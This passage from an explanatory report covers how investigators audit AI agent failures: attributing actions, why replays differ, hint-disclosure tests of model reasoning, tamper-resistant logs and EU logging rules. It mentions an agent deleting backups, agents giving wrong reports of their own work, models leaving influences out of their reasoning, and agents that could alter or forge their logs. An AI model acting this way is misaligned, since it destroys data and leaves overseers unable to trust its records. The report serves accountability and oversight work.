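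Finding the agent that caused a failure was much harder. With the agents' names removed from transcripts, the method identified the right agent in 21.5–24.5% of cases, compared with 0–4.2% without the hidden pattern. Even with complete transcripts, automated analysis named the right agent in only 33–54% of cases and found the decisive mistake in 10–26%.

The method also has to be in place before anything goes wrong, because it relies on a pattern added to the text as the agents write it. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and the researchers did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it. The method can show who wrote a passage only if the passage survives, so it can't recover a command that nobody recorded.

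Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three tests relied on their own tools and that independent replication would strengthen the case. They examined no commercial systems and did not fully audit any agent. Their results show that better records are technically feasible, but not that an auditor could use them to reach a reliable verdict after a real accident.

### Why a replay may not repeat the failure

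Investigators could trace Knight Capital's loss to one server and an old piece of code. An AI agent's failure may be harder to trace because the agent may act differently when an investigator gives it the same input again.

Random sampling is one reason, and an investigator can turn it off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero. The software then always picks the most likely next fragment of text, so the same input should produce the same output. In practice it often doesn't, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained in September 2025. The company, which develops AI models, traced the problem to the way servers handle many users at once:

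1. A computer chip rounds numbers as it adds them, so the order of addition can change the total. If it kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then another 4 would give 1,000, because each 4 would disappear in rounding. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,010.
2. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, and therefore the order of addition.
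3. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at different times.
4. If two possible fragments are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one comes first. All the text after that point may then differ too.

Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 said the physicist was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". The most common complete answer appeared only 78 times, so a single replay would have had less than an 8% chance of matching a given original.

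The difference is harmless in a biography, but in an agent it could change a command and everything that follows.

The company fixed this by making the chip add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 55 seconds with the new method, or 42 seconds after one improvement. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the method, so the slowdown could shrink further.

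A bank or hospital that rents a model usually can't make this change itself, because the supplier controls the servers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors could also alter a model's responses. The effect was especially strong in models that reason at length, because a small early difference could lead to a different line of reasoning. To replay a run exactly, an investigator would need the same model, an equivalent setup and every result the agent had received from its tools.

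If the log contains the agent's commands, investigators can see what it did without a replay. A replay is more useful for finding out why. They could change one detail in it, such as the name of a storage volume, and see whether the agent still deletes the volume. If the system reliably does the same thing when given the same inputs, any difference must come from that change.

If an agent doesn't act the same way every time, investigators can test whether a detail influenced it by running it many times with and without that detail and comparing the results. If an agent deleted a volume in 40 of 100 runs when the volume's name included "staging" and in 10 of 100 when it did not, that would be good evidence that the name mattered. But if the agent makes the mistake only once in 10,000 runs, 100 runs will almost certainly not reproduce it.

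### How often models disclose what influenced them

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Investigators can learn more from that text than from an explanation the model gives afterwards, like the PocketOS agent's "confession". But even the earlier text can leave out something important.

Researchers can measure whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by asking it an exam question twice, once without a hint and once with one that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

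In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. He found that a hint had influenced the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. In those runs, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). A model's type and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Young also cites a 2025 study in which the rates were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

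The percentages depend partly on how the reasoning is judged. Young used three automated methods to judge the same 10,276 cases, and their overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed with each other little more often than expected by chance.

An investigator who can see only the models' final answers will miss most of their acknowledgements of hints. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence of a hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out much of the reasoning, including the hint.

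Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can leave out the hint and still be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model may also mention a hint while checking its answer, even though the hint played no part in the reasoning. The experiments covered only small and medium-sized models, but the objection applies to any test that just looks for a mention of the hint.

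These tests use exam questions, so they don't show how often a trading or coding agent would disclose an influence, but they do show why an agent's silence is weak evidence that nothing influenced it. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that hostile text on a web page influenced an agent, and the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the text. If the model discloses 90% of such influences and never invents one, the chance falls to 9%. If it discloses only 40%, the chance is still 38%. After a real accident, the investigator would rarely know the model's disclosure rate.

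OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so newer models are not necessarily easier to check.

### Whether agents leave better records than people

Human decisions often leave little evidence. A doctor who approves a queue of prescription renewals may record only the approvals, and a trader may not remember months later why they bought a share. People also give mistaken or self-serving explanations. Lotfi and colleagues argue that agents could be easier to audit than the human processes they replace, because software can automatically record each step in a form that others can verify.

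An agent's actions are easier to audit than a person's. The agent works through software, so a company can record every command, the exact text the model received and every result that came back. The company can also rerun the agent a hundred times, which nobody can do with a doctor. The advantage is less clear for reasons, because even a long written explanation from a model may omit what influenced the decision.

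The advantage also depends on how the company keeps the log. The software that carries out the agent's commands should write the log, because an agent's own report can be wrong, as some were in the experiments by Kaya and colleagues. The log also has to cover every route the agent can use, because a program that records only calls to approved tools will miss a command sent some other way.

The log must also be somewhere the agent can't change it. An agent could delete a log stored beside its work as easily as the PocketOS agent deleted the backups. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs on four levels:

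- Level 0: anyone with access can change the log without leaving a trace.
- Level 1: the system accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones.
- Level 2: each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the links that follow.
- Level 3: the system also signs the entries with a secret key, so an outsider can verify them.

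Aegis produces Level 3 logs. But if the agent can get the signing key, it can produce a false log that passes the check, so a separate service should hold the key. Signing a log after an accident doesn't rule out earlier changes, and no level of protection can restore an event that was never recorded.

Several companies may each hold part of the record of what an agent did. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a supervisor may see only the agent's final output, while another company controls the logs of the tool call that caused the problem. A customer could require access to those logs in its contract, but it needs to do so before an accident.

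Complete logs can also expose private information. The record of a prescription agent's conversations would contain patients' illnesses, medicines and symptoms. Jenkins and colleagues suggest giving different people access to different parts of the record and keeping evidence needed for an investigation longer than routine data. These measures would reduce the risk, but someone would still have to decide what to keep before knowing what an investigator will need.

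### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't itself require hashes or signatures.

The duty has not yet taken effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that came into force in July changed the start dates for the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as assessing whether someone can repay a loan, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

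The Act's high-risk category would usually exclude ordinary coding agents, like those at Cline and PocketOS, and most trading agents, even though these can cause serious harm. However, EU financial rules already require trading firms to keep records.

For high-risk systems, companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. That would be long enough to investigate a deleted database. But a cancer that mammography software missed may go undetected for two or three years, and by then the company may have deleted the log.
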